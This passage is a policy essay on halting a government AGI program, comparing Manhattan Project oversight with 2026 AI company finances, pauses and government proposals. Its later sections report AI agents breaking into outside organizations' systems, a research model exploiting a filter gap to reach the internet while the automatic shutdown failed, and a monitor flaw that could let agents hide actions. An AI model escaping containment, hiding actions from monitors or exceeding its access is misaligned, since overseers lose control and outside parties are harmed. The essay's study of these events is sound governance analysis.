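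NASA's worry about losing its alternative has since grown, because SpaceX plans to retire Dragon in a few years. Boeing's fixed price has also become softer. In September 2026 NASA said that further Starliner upgrades and the certification of a new rocket would cost it another $359 million, according to ABC News' *NASA ramps up support to get Boeing's astronaut capsule flying after fiasco* (2026). Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reported that NASA also plans to buy two more Starliner flights, even though its inspector general had questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing three months earlier, after finding that NASA had authorized flights too soon. In 2019 the inspector general's office had also objected to earlier extra payments. It put the amount questioned then at $43 million in its June summary but at $187 million in NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future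 Space Economy*.

NASA has become stricter about safety over the same period. In early February 2026 its officials still thought Starliner might carry a crew by the end of the year. NASA now plans to fly it without a crew in December or January and to wait until mid-2028 before putting astronauts on board, so that Boeing can redesign the thruster valves, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). The shuttle's managers had neither the extra money nor the extra time. NASA can wait partly because Dragon is still flying, and the choice will be harder if Starliner is not ready when Dragon retires.

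## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves ran it from September 1942, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the weapon. Advocates of a government AGI program, including the US commission that recommended one in 2024, cite the project's speed and scale. It achieved both partly because hardly anyone outside it could stop it.

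### From five million dollars to two billion

The project began with a real approval requirement. In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt told his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to begin production without further permission, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that in December Bush estimated that engineering planning and pilot plants would cost four or five million dollars.

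Roosevelt approved a production program in June 1942 and a full set of plants on December 28. Bush's report that month itemized about $500 million of spending, but the government eventually spent more than $2 billion, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. That is roughly $35 billion at today's prices. Bush's schedule was far more accurate than his cost figure. He thought bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, and the first test took place on July 16 of that year.

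Late in 1942 the project's leaders asked for authority to let the Army sign contracts for more money than it had available. In a war economy, though, labor and materials were scarcer than money, as they were in the socialist economies Kornai studied. Groves obtained the right to use the highest priority rating, AAA, whenever a lower one was not enough, and other wartime programs had to wait for the resources the project took. In *"Always" the Target?* (1995), Makhijani quotes an Army history, according to which the project at times used more AAA ratings than all other programs combined.

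### Money that Congress could not examine

*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), by Robert Patterson, the War Department's second-ranking civilian, explained how the department paid for the project. The money came from the Army engineers' budget and from a general fund called "Expediting Production". In closed sessions, officials told a House subcommittee that they needed such large sums for an important secret project. War Department leaders had told a few congressional leaders more in 1944. The usual count is seven of the 531 members of Congress, although Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* gives eight.

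In February 1945 Patterson asked another subcommittee for permission to move more money into the fund. He told its members that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and refused to answer several other questions. They did not object. A legislator who voted no would have risked being blamed for losing the war, without knowing what he had voted against.

Some members of Congress tried to investigate the project. Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of wartime waste, wanted his committee to inspect the plutonium plant in Washington state, but the War Department refused. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war at the time, recalled in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) that Truman had "loyally accepted" this. But Truman had sent him a less friendly letter in March 1944, writing that responsibility for any waste rested "squarely on the War Department".

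Congressman Albert Engel went further and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson thought a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads would satisfy Engel for a while, and recommended showing him one. In May, Engel and four colleagues toured the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They could judge whether the houses had cost too much, but they had little basis for judging whether the bomb was worth building, and the Army had already built the plants.

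Officials expected to have to account for the project after the war. Groves recalled in his 1962 memoir that Jack Madigan, a War Department official, had said that if the project succeeded, Congress would not investigate it, and if it failed, Congress would investigate nothing else. Such a threat does little to control costs, and it gives managers a reason to keep going, because stopping would bring on the investigation at once.

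### Byrnes asks for a second opinion

James Byrnes, who directed the wartime economy for Roosevelt, made the most serious attempt to check the project from outside. On March 3, 1945, he warned the president that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance that the bomb would work. The figure probably included money committed but not yet spent. If the project failed, he wrote, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". He pointed out that even eminent scientists might continue a project rather than admit failure, and suggested a quick review by a few scientists with no connection to it.

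Roosevelt passed the proposal to Stimson, the official responsible for the project. In his diary for March 15, Stimson called the memorandum "rather silly". He removed its author's name when he published the entry, but the date and the proposal match Byrnes's memorandum. At lunch that day, Stimson gave Roosevelt a list of the project's scientists, including four Nobel laureates, and told him that practically every physicist of standing was already working on it. Roosevelt ordered no outside review before he died four weeks later.

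Stimson had answered a question about independence by citing evidence of talent. But the difficulty he identified was real, because the project had hired most of the people who could have judged it. Merging AI laboratories would create the same problem.

Byrnes was wrong to fear that the bomb would fail, but he could not have known that, and a short review would have done little harm. He then changed sides, in a sense. Truman, who became president in April, appointed him to the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use. According to a biographer whom Makhijani cites, Byrnes wanted to use the bomb quickly to "show results". Truman's own interest in wasteful spending had also faded. Wellerstein reports in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, drawing on Groves's notes, that Truman showed no concern about the money when Groves briefed him on April 25.

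### Strict about methods

Inside the project, managers dropped ideas that did not work, including Los Alamos's early plan to use plutonium in a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of nuclear material into another to start the explosion. In the spring of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group measured the first plutonium made in a reactor and found that it contained plutonium-240, an isotope whose atoms often split on their own and release neutrons. These neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully met, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little force.

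Removing the isotope would have required another enormous plant. In July, Oppenheimer, Groves and their senior colleagues abandoned the plutonium gun, and Los Alamos reorganized around implosion, a much harder method that uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. Lobbying could not change the measurement, and ignoring it would have produced a dud.

But the decision did not threaten the project. The gun design still worked for uranium, and implosion offered a use for plutonium plants that cost about $390 million. If Segrè's result had ruled out every design, his superiors would have found it much harder to accept.

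The project also paid for several ways of making bomb material before anyone knew which would work. The 1942 plan included reactors to make plutonium, a plant that separated uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers, and another that used magnets. In Qian and Xu's model, funding several methods at once makes sense when experts cannot pick the winner in advance, provided the funder drops the losers. Groves dropped one method, the centrifuge, but he kept the others and later added a fourth. By 1945 no single uranium method was producing enough, so engineers ran the material through three of them in turn.

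Outside advice had some influence in late 1942, when a committee under the chemical engineer Warren Lewis reviewed the competing methods and the project's leaders compromised with it on a smaller magnetic plant. The committee advised on how to make a bomb, whereas Byrnes wanted reviewers who might question whether to continue.

### After the German threat

Most of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos found that Germany was nowhere near building one. German work had never left the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942, according to Atomic Archive. Makhijani argues that the discovery made no difference because the project had acquired its own momentum. Roosevelt had never made the project's funding depend on the German threat, so no one had to decide whether to continue once that threat was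 disproved.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, asked to leave after learning in November 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union but let him go on condition that he kept his reasons to himself, according to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*. He was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos on moral grounds during the war. The work continued without him, and he could not persuade anyone else because he had to keep silent.

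Much of this story comes from an article Rotblat published in 1985. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) found the story more complicated than the popular version. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (Underwood, 2013) reported that Rotblat's own papers contradict parts of the story. Rotblat certainly left the project, but his motives at the time are less clear.

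Other scientists objected later, mostly to how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 a group in Chicago under James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb before using it on Japan. Stimson referred such objections to a panel of four physicists, all leaders of the project. The panel replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had no special competence in political or military questions. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard urging restraint, but officials did not show it to Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6.

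The government had a strong reason to finish the bomb even after Germany surrendered in May, so continuing was not necessarily a case of a soft budget constraint. The United States was still at war with Japan, and Stimson wrote that he had been told to expect over a million American casualties from an invasion. Historians have found much lower figures in some of the military's planning papers. But the government had already spent most of the money, and a bomb that might shorten the war even slightly was probably worth the remaining cost.

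Officials were already considering Japan as a target before Germany collapsed. According to minutes from May 1943, the project's senior overseers generally thought the best first target would be a Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. They reasoned that if the bomb failed to explode, it would sink in deep water, and that the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from it. Makhijani thinks the scientists would have been astonished to hear this, but he calls the discussion a "blue-sky exercise".

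The evidence about Roosevelt's intentions is weaker. Groves recalled about twenty years later that the president had raised the possibility of bombing Germany at a meeting in December 1944, but neither Groves's notes from the meeting nor Stimson's diary mentions it.

These records show that Japan was a possible target early on, but not that Roosevelt would have approved the project without a German threat. That question matters for judging the decision to start the project, but by 1945 the war with Japan was reason enough to finish it. Soon after Japan surrendered, the Army closed the least efficient uranium plants but kept making bombs.

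### Whether the air could burn

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction throughout the atmosphere. At high enough temperatures, nitrogen nuclei in the air can fuse and release energy, but hot air also loses energy as radiation. If the gain exceeded the loss, the reaction could heat the surrounding air and spread. Hans Bethe, who soon led the theorists at Los Alamos, quickly concluded that the reaction would not spread.

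Teller and Emil Konopinski apparently wrote a report on the question in 1943, but historians know of it only from references. People usually cite a calculation by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated August 14, 1946, thirteen months after the first test, Trinity. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) wrongly dates that calculation to six months before the test.

The three physicists deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts more easily than anyone expected. They still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at about 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose 1.6 units of energy for every unit it gained. Only a bomb far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature, and even then another kind of energy loss would stop the reaction. They concluded that the fire could not be expected to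 spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence poor. A more thorough calculation in 1979 ruled out the possibility that the fire would spread.

Later accounts differ on how worried people were. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. The 1946 report contains no such probability. Bethe recalled in 1991 that the physicists had known ignition was impossible, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In October 1945, however, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen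 bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safer.

If Compton's memory was accurate, he had set his own safety threshold. No known document required anyone to halt work if the calculation came out badly, or set the level of risk at which they should do so. It is also unclear who had to approve the test. In *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, Anders (1988) searched the published histories and found no clear evidence that the question of approval had reached either Roosevelt or Truman.

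The project's leaders would almost certainly have stopped if Bethe had found that a bomb was likely to ignite the atmosphere, since that would have killed everyone on both sides, including them. A one-in-a-thousand chance would have made the decision much harder. The same few people would have had to weigh that risk against the needs of the war, in secret, relying on a calculation by their own staff.

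Trinity also posed a smaller but much more likely danger: radioactive fallout. Groves delayed the test by an hour and a half because of rain, but he wanted a result before Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. The Army had soldiers and trucks ready to evacuate nearby residents but evacuated nobody. Monitors measured high radiation in a canyon about 20 miles away and only later discovered that a family lived near it.

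## Who can stop an AI company today

The private companies that build frontier AI depend on investors who can turn them down and customers who can leave. The Manhattan Project had no such restraint, and a government AGI program wouldn't either. But investors and customers mostly refuse for financial reasons, and the companies still decide whether to halt a dangerous training run.

### What investors, lenders and customers can refuse

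OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended November 2026 with annualized revenue (a full year's sales projected from recent ones) of about $50 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The figure had barely moved in two months, after growth of 50 percent between the second and third quarters, and was 20 percent lower than the company had hoped. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also links the slowdown to the company's newest model.

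Landymore put OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $13.5 billion, while The Next Web reported an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion. By either measure, the company spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that OpenAI's internal documents had once projected a loss of $14 billion for all of 2026, though that projection may have defined losses differently. No law makes a private company stop when it loses this much, but it has to find someone willing to cover the losses.

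In February 2026 Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $110 billion in OpenAI, with part of Amazon's share depending on conditions OpenAI had not yet met. Landymore cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was later struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. This is good evidence that OpenAI's budget has a limit, since none of these investors has to provide the next installment.

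Some of these investors, however, have mixed motives. Amazon sells computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so both earn money when OpenAI buys from them. Suppose a chip supplier is deciding whether to invest $10 billion in an AI company, and expects the shares to be worth only $8 billion. An ordinary fund would refuse. But if the company will spend the money on chips that bring the supplier $3 billion in profit, the supplier gains $1 billion overall, so it invests. A government makes the same kind of calculation when it counts the jobs at a failing project as a benefit of funding it.

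Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is in a stronger position. Its annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May, and it was on course for its first profitable quarter, according to Lichtenberg. (Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not, so their revenue figures are not directly comparable.) Anthropic went public in November, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore. OpenAI's operating loss last quarter was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding.

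Anthropic's new shareholders can sell their shares, but they cannot take back the $81 billion they invested, so the company may not have to ask them for more for quite some time. This does not make its budget soft, because the investors chose to provide the money in advance.

Lenders finance many of the data centers these companies use. They can refuse a new loan or charge more for it, but once a data center is half built, they face the same choice as the bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, which must either lend more or lose much of what it has already lent. AI chips are also poor collateral because they lose value quickly when better ones appear.

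Customers can say no to an AI company faster than anyone else, because many can switch to a rival's model within days. OpenAI's flat revenue shows how quickly a disappointing model hurts sales. But customers leave when a model is less useful than its rivals, so a company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose them too.

### The federal "backstop"

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted banks, private equity firms and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She mentioned a federal "backstop", or guarantee, which would lower the company's borrowing costs. Within hours she said the word had muddied her point, and that she had meant that government and industry both had to help build the country's industrial capacity.

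OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. But he supported guarantees for American chip factories. OpenAI had written to the White House in October asking it to widen a tax credit to cover AI data centers and servers. Tax relief was one of the four ways Kornai listed of softening a budget, but a credit open to every company is an ordinary subsidy unless the government enlarges it when a company is in trouble.

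A guarantee can soften a company's budget before the government pays anything. Suppose a bank considers lending $10 billion to build a data center. It sees a 10 percent chance of default and would lose 60 percent of the loan if that happened, so its expected loss is $600 million. If it thinks the government would cover half of any loss, its expected loss falls to $300 million. The bank can then charge less interest, and the company can afford to build more. This can happen even if nobody has promised the bank anything and the company's managers haven't asked for help.

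David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied to Friar that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five companies building frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. That argument makes the refusal more credible than a promise alone would, because a government with several suppliers loses less when it lets one fail.

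It works less well if the companies fail together. A fall in demand for AI would hurt all five, and one large failure could spread through their shared lenders and suppliers. In the post rejecting guarantees, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, much of it for chips and data centers from other companies. Sacks's refusal was also easy to make at the time, since OpenAI could still raise private money. His successors might have to refuse again when several large companies are close to default.

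### Proposals for public ownership

By June 2026 the discussion had moved from guarantees to shares. On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill that would impose a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, paid with half of their stock. A public fund would hold the shares and give Americans dividends, voting rights and representation on company boards, according to Lichtenberg.

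Three days later Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said. Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials for months and had proposed a public wealth fund in April. Sacks, who had left his White House post, objected that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He warned that the United States could beat China in AI and still end up with a Chinese-style system for scoring and controlling its citizens.

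These plans would affect companies' budgets differently. A tax paid in shares gives a company no new money, so Sanders's bill would not be a rescue. If the government bought new shares, the company could spend the money. Trump did not specify which of these he meant, and Lichtenberg called a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars "a bailout in a blazer".

Any large stake would give the government a reason to rescue the company later and could make a safety gate more expensive to enforce. Suppose a public fund owns half of a company worth $1 trillion, and a six-month halt would cut the company's value by 10 percent. The fund would lose $50 billion, and voters who receive its dividends might notice. Sanders wanted public votes partly so that the public could influence the companies, and the fund's board members could still press for safety, but doing so would cost the people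 they represent money.

Kornai thought that managers learn to expect help by watching what happens to similar firms. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that Lichtenberg cites, found that the Trump administration already had stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel. An AI executive could reasonably conclude that the government no longer treats such investments as exceptional.

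In August, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made the most direct case for a rescue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argued that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while open and Chinese competitors give away models that are only slightly behind. They called the two companies "too valuable to let die" for the public, and said the government should take them over if investors abandoned them as a result. Under their proposal, the companies' research would move to something like national laboratories, and their data centers would become regulated utilities.

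The proposal was not meant to save the owners. Investors and executives would get no golden parachute, and researchers would have to accept pay closer to the civil service's. South Korea did something similar when it transferred a bankrupt carmaker's holdings to a rival, as did China when it replaced the owners of Tsinghua Unigroup. An executive who expects to lose everything still has a reason to avoid failure, even if the laboratory will continue without him. His researchers may worry less, and lenders would watch the company closely only if they expected to share the losses.

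There is some tension in the argument, because if free models are nearly as good, the public could use those and would lose little when the companies closed. Schneier and Sanders would answer that the companies' scientists keep producing useful innovations and that many people depend on their products. This is a stronger reason to keep the staff and services than to keep the two organizations. Anthropic's share sale three months later showed that investors had not rejected both companies.

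Their plan also would not create a government AGI program as defined earlier. They called the goal of replacing humans with AGI "fanciful and anti-social" and wanted public laboratories to limit training according to its costs and benefits. But a later government that inherited the laboratories could revive the goal.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its most advanced work for safety reasons. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, the framework requires adequate safeguards during development, not only at release.

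The first pause followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser.) According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then gradually restored the work. On August 7 it decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

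OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause had ended by the time of the announcement, but the company's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of safe behavior. Many other experiments with Astra were also waiting for more secure computers.

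OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the changes, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The alarm rules rightly put the burden of proof on those who would continue the work. Staff are supposed to pause it if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same rule. On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the booster would fail.

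On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the Astra model had reached the Critical level and described the stronger safeguards needed to release it. Reaching the threshold changed how OpenAI would develop and release Astra but did not end the project. This resembles a gate that requires a repair, which is the easiest kind to enforce.

### The escape in September

The new safeguards failed less than three weeks later. On September 20, an OpenAI research model was running practice searches on a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for about two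 and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI then extended the stop to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. The company acknowledged, in a passage quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. It said it would resume work after confirming the repair and staging further attacks on its own system. It planned to start a fresh training run instead of continuing to train the model that had escaped.

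Training resumed on October 1. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, although the wider pause began somewhat after the September 20 incident. During the pause, OpenAI ordered teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

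OpenAI described its new system on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and public release as separate stages. Training now takes place offline, monitoring automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That would be a large improvement on two and a half hours, but it helps only if somebody gives the order or the monitor notices the problem.

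These pauses are better evidence of a working safety gate than most of the cases above. OpenAI stopped valuable work in the middle of a race, over an incident that apparently did little damage, and it published its own failures. But neither pause lasted much more than two weeks, and both ended when the company itself judged its repairs sufficient. Nobody knows whether it would have waited six months if the repairs had proved difficult.

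OpenAI also had its own reasons to act, because its agents had broken into other organizations' systems and the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face incident. A company that loses control of its agents can face lawsuits and lose customers. Those pressures are probably stronger when a failure is visible and harms outsiders than when staff only suspect that a model is dangerous.

Outside experts now have more access to OpenAI's systems. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research tested its internal systems earlier in 2026 and found new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to Reuters, OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organizations would examine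 its models and safeguards from inside the company. These organizations can make their findings public, which makes a weak safety case harder to defend, but the framework leaves the decision with OpenAI's leaders.

OpenAI has gone further in principle than in practice. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

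### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, contained one of the clearest stopping rules any developer had adopted. If its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, the company would pause training until the measures caught up. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with a policy that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new policy no longer commits Anthropic to stop whenever its safeguards fall behind. According to Time, the company would consider a delay if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

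Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals so that outsiders could judge its progress. Critics replied that a promise to pause is little use if it lapses when competition intensifies, because that is when a company would be most tempted to continue.

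Both arguments have some merit. In the earlier example, a funder that feared a rival's victory would stop only if the expected harm was three times as high, and Anthropic's reasoning has the same structure. Changing the policy in advance was arguably more honest than waiving it in an emergency. But Anthropic's leaders now judge both whether the company is ahead and whether the danger is serious, and a mistake about either would let the work continue.

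When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that its commitment to safe scaling had not changed and that its guardrails prevented the behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The claim about guardrails is hard to accept in full, since Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and broke into three organizations' systems.

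The companies increasingly want to slow down together. Altman backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. In a post summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause had hurt its competitive position and proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to prove its safeguards. It did not say where the first threshold should be or how to pass it. Competitors that agree to restrict their work can also break antitrust law, and TechSpot reported in September that the calls for a slowdown had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

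### A voluntary review before release

An executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 invited AI companies to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day government review before public release. The US government could have imposed a common rule instead. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, and Trump had declined to sign a reportedly stronger order a few weeks before.

A model that will be replaced in six months loses a sixth of its time on the market to a 30-day review and half to a 90-day review. Companies are more likely to volunteer for the shorter review, but it gives reviewers less time to find a problem and the developer less time to fix it.

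By the definitions used here, the review is a reporting rule and not a safety gate, because a company can decline to take part or release the model whatever the reviewers think. The political risk of ignoring a serious warning may be enough to stop a release in some cases. The review also comes too late for problems that arise during training. OpenAI's model escaped in September while it was still in training, so a check before release would have found the problem only after the escape.

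### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but early in 2026 Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. The government's reaction to the refusal suggests how it might treat a contractor that stopped an AGI program.

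Defense Department officials said they had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, and that the law already restricted surveillance. They objected to the veto. In their view, elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use a lawful weapon or tool, and a supplier that could withhold its product during an operation would endanger soldiers. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without people. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered but legally obtained data into a detailed picture of a person's life.

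Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally used against suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries, or compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth applied the label, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Altman said this agreement respected similar limits, although it allowed all lawful uses.

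Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under another law, while it considered the case.

The dispute was about how the military could use a finished model, so it is only indirect evidence about a halt to training. Still, Anthropic was able to refuse because it had other customers. The contract's maximum value was less than half a percent of the company's annualized revenue in May, though the supply chain label put much more revenue at risk by discouraging defense contractors from using Claude. A company that worked only for a government AGI program would have no other income to rely on if it refused.

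The Defense Department could punish Anthropic because other companies were ready to supply the department. Competition among suppliers makes it easier for a government to drop a company that wastes money, and just as easy to drop one that refuses to continue for safety reasons.

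## Whether a government AGI program could be stopped, and what rules would help

Writers on a national AGI program mostly agree that somebody should be able to stop it, but disagree about whether one government program would be easier or harder to stop than several competing companies.

### The case that nobody would stop it

A program that merged the country's AI laboratories would combine most of the conditions that made refusal difficult in earlier cases. Congress would be its only source of money, and secrecy might keep most members from judging what they were paying for, as it did during the Manhattan Project. No other supplier could take over the work. Reviewers could not reliably predict a model's abilities before it was trained. The officials who ran the program might also decide whether it had passed its tests, like the NASA manager who six times waived a launch constraint on the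 boosters he managed.

Independent judges would be scarce too. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that the project might absorb most of the AI companies' staff. She suggested recruiting reviewers from independent safety groups such as METR and Redwood Research, but these groups are small. General expertise in machine learning is a poor substitute, since most of the 111 AI experts in a survey she cites had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic AI risk.

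The research group Forethought argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a government that had justified a single project by the need to beat China would find it hard to explain slowing down, even though pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead and should then leave more time for a pause. Forethought also argued that a single project's safeguards would be easy to reverse, because they would depend on policy and not on competition. Its best guess was that centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, though it stressed its uncertainty.

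Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argued that a racing project might never even consider halting. Noticing and solving safety problems takes time, so a project in a hurry would tend to solve only the easiest ones. Barnett and Scher want an international halt, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction the likely result of building superhuman AI soon. Readers who think AI is easier to control will find a racing project less alarming, but the argument about haste does not depend on Barnett and Scher's estimate of the danger.

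The foreign rival matters most, because it tripled the expected harm needed to stop the last stage in the earlier safety-gate calculation. Standard investment theory advises waiting when the outcome is very uncertain. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tried to explain why the United States and China are speeding up instead, with a model in which each country fears the other will move first.

That fear can also rest on bad information. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that secrecy helped cause Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead. An AGI program's managers would benefit from a frightening estimate of China's progress, so Hastings-Woodhouse wanted a separate body to make the estimate.

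### The case that stopping it would be easier

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought a country might want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, and that competing companies could do this only if they all agreed to wait. He also trusted the courts, laws and military traditions that control nuclear weapons more than he trusted chief executives or nonprofit boards.

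Aschenbrenner was not confident that the government would run an AGI project well. He imagined its leaders considering a three-month delay because their safety measurements had become ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrived that China had stolen the model and was racing ahead. A single chain of command would settle who made the decision, but the person at the top would feel as much pressure to continue as any executive.

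Hastings-Woodhouse saw one clear advantage in centralization, since the project could set a single threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. Barnett and Scher, who oppose the project, conceded that it might make a later halt simpler to arrange, because the government would have fewer developers to coordinate and the project's engineers could turn to building the technology needed to enforce the halt.

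Government funding could also make an AGI program easier to pause or end. A government laboratory has no share price and does not need next quarter's sales to pay for its computers. NASA kept the shuttle program going through 32 months without a flight after the Challenger accident, and few companies could suspend their main product for that long. Congress also votes on most agencies' money every year, and opponents of the Superconducting Super Collider used one of those votes to end the project. But the US commission that called for an AGI program in 2024 also wanted multiyear contracting authority, which would make the yearly vote less useful. A yearly vote is also too slow to deal with a danger that appears in the middle of a training run.

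Centralization would give a president a much better way to stop the work, but it would do less to make a president want to stop it.

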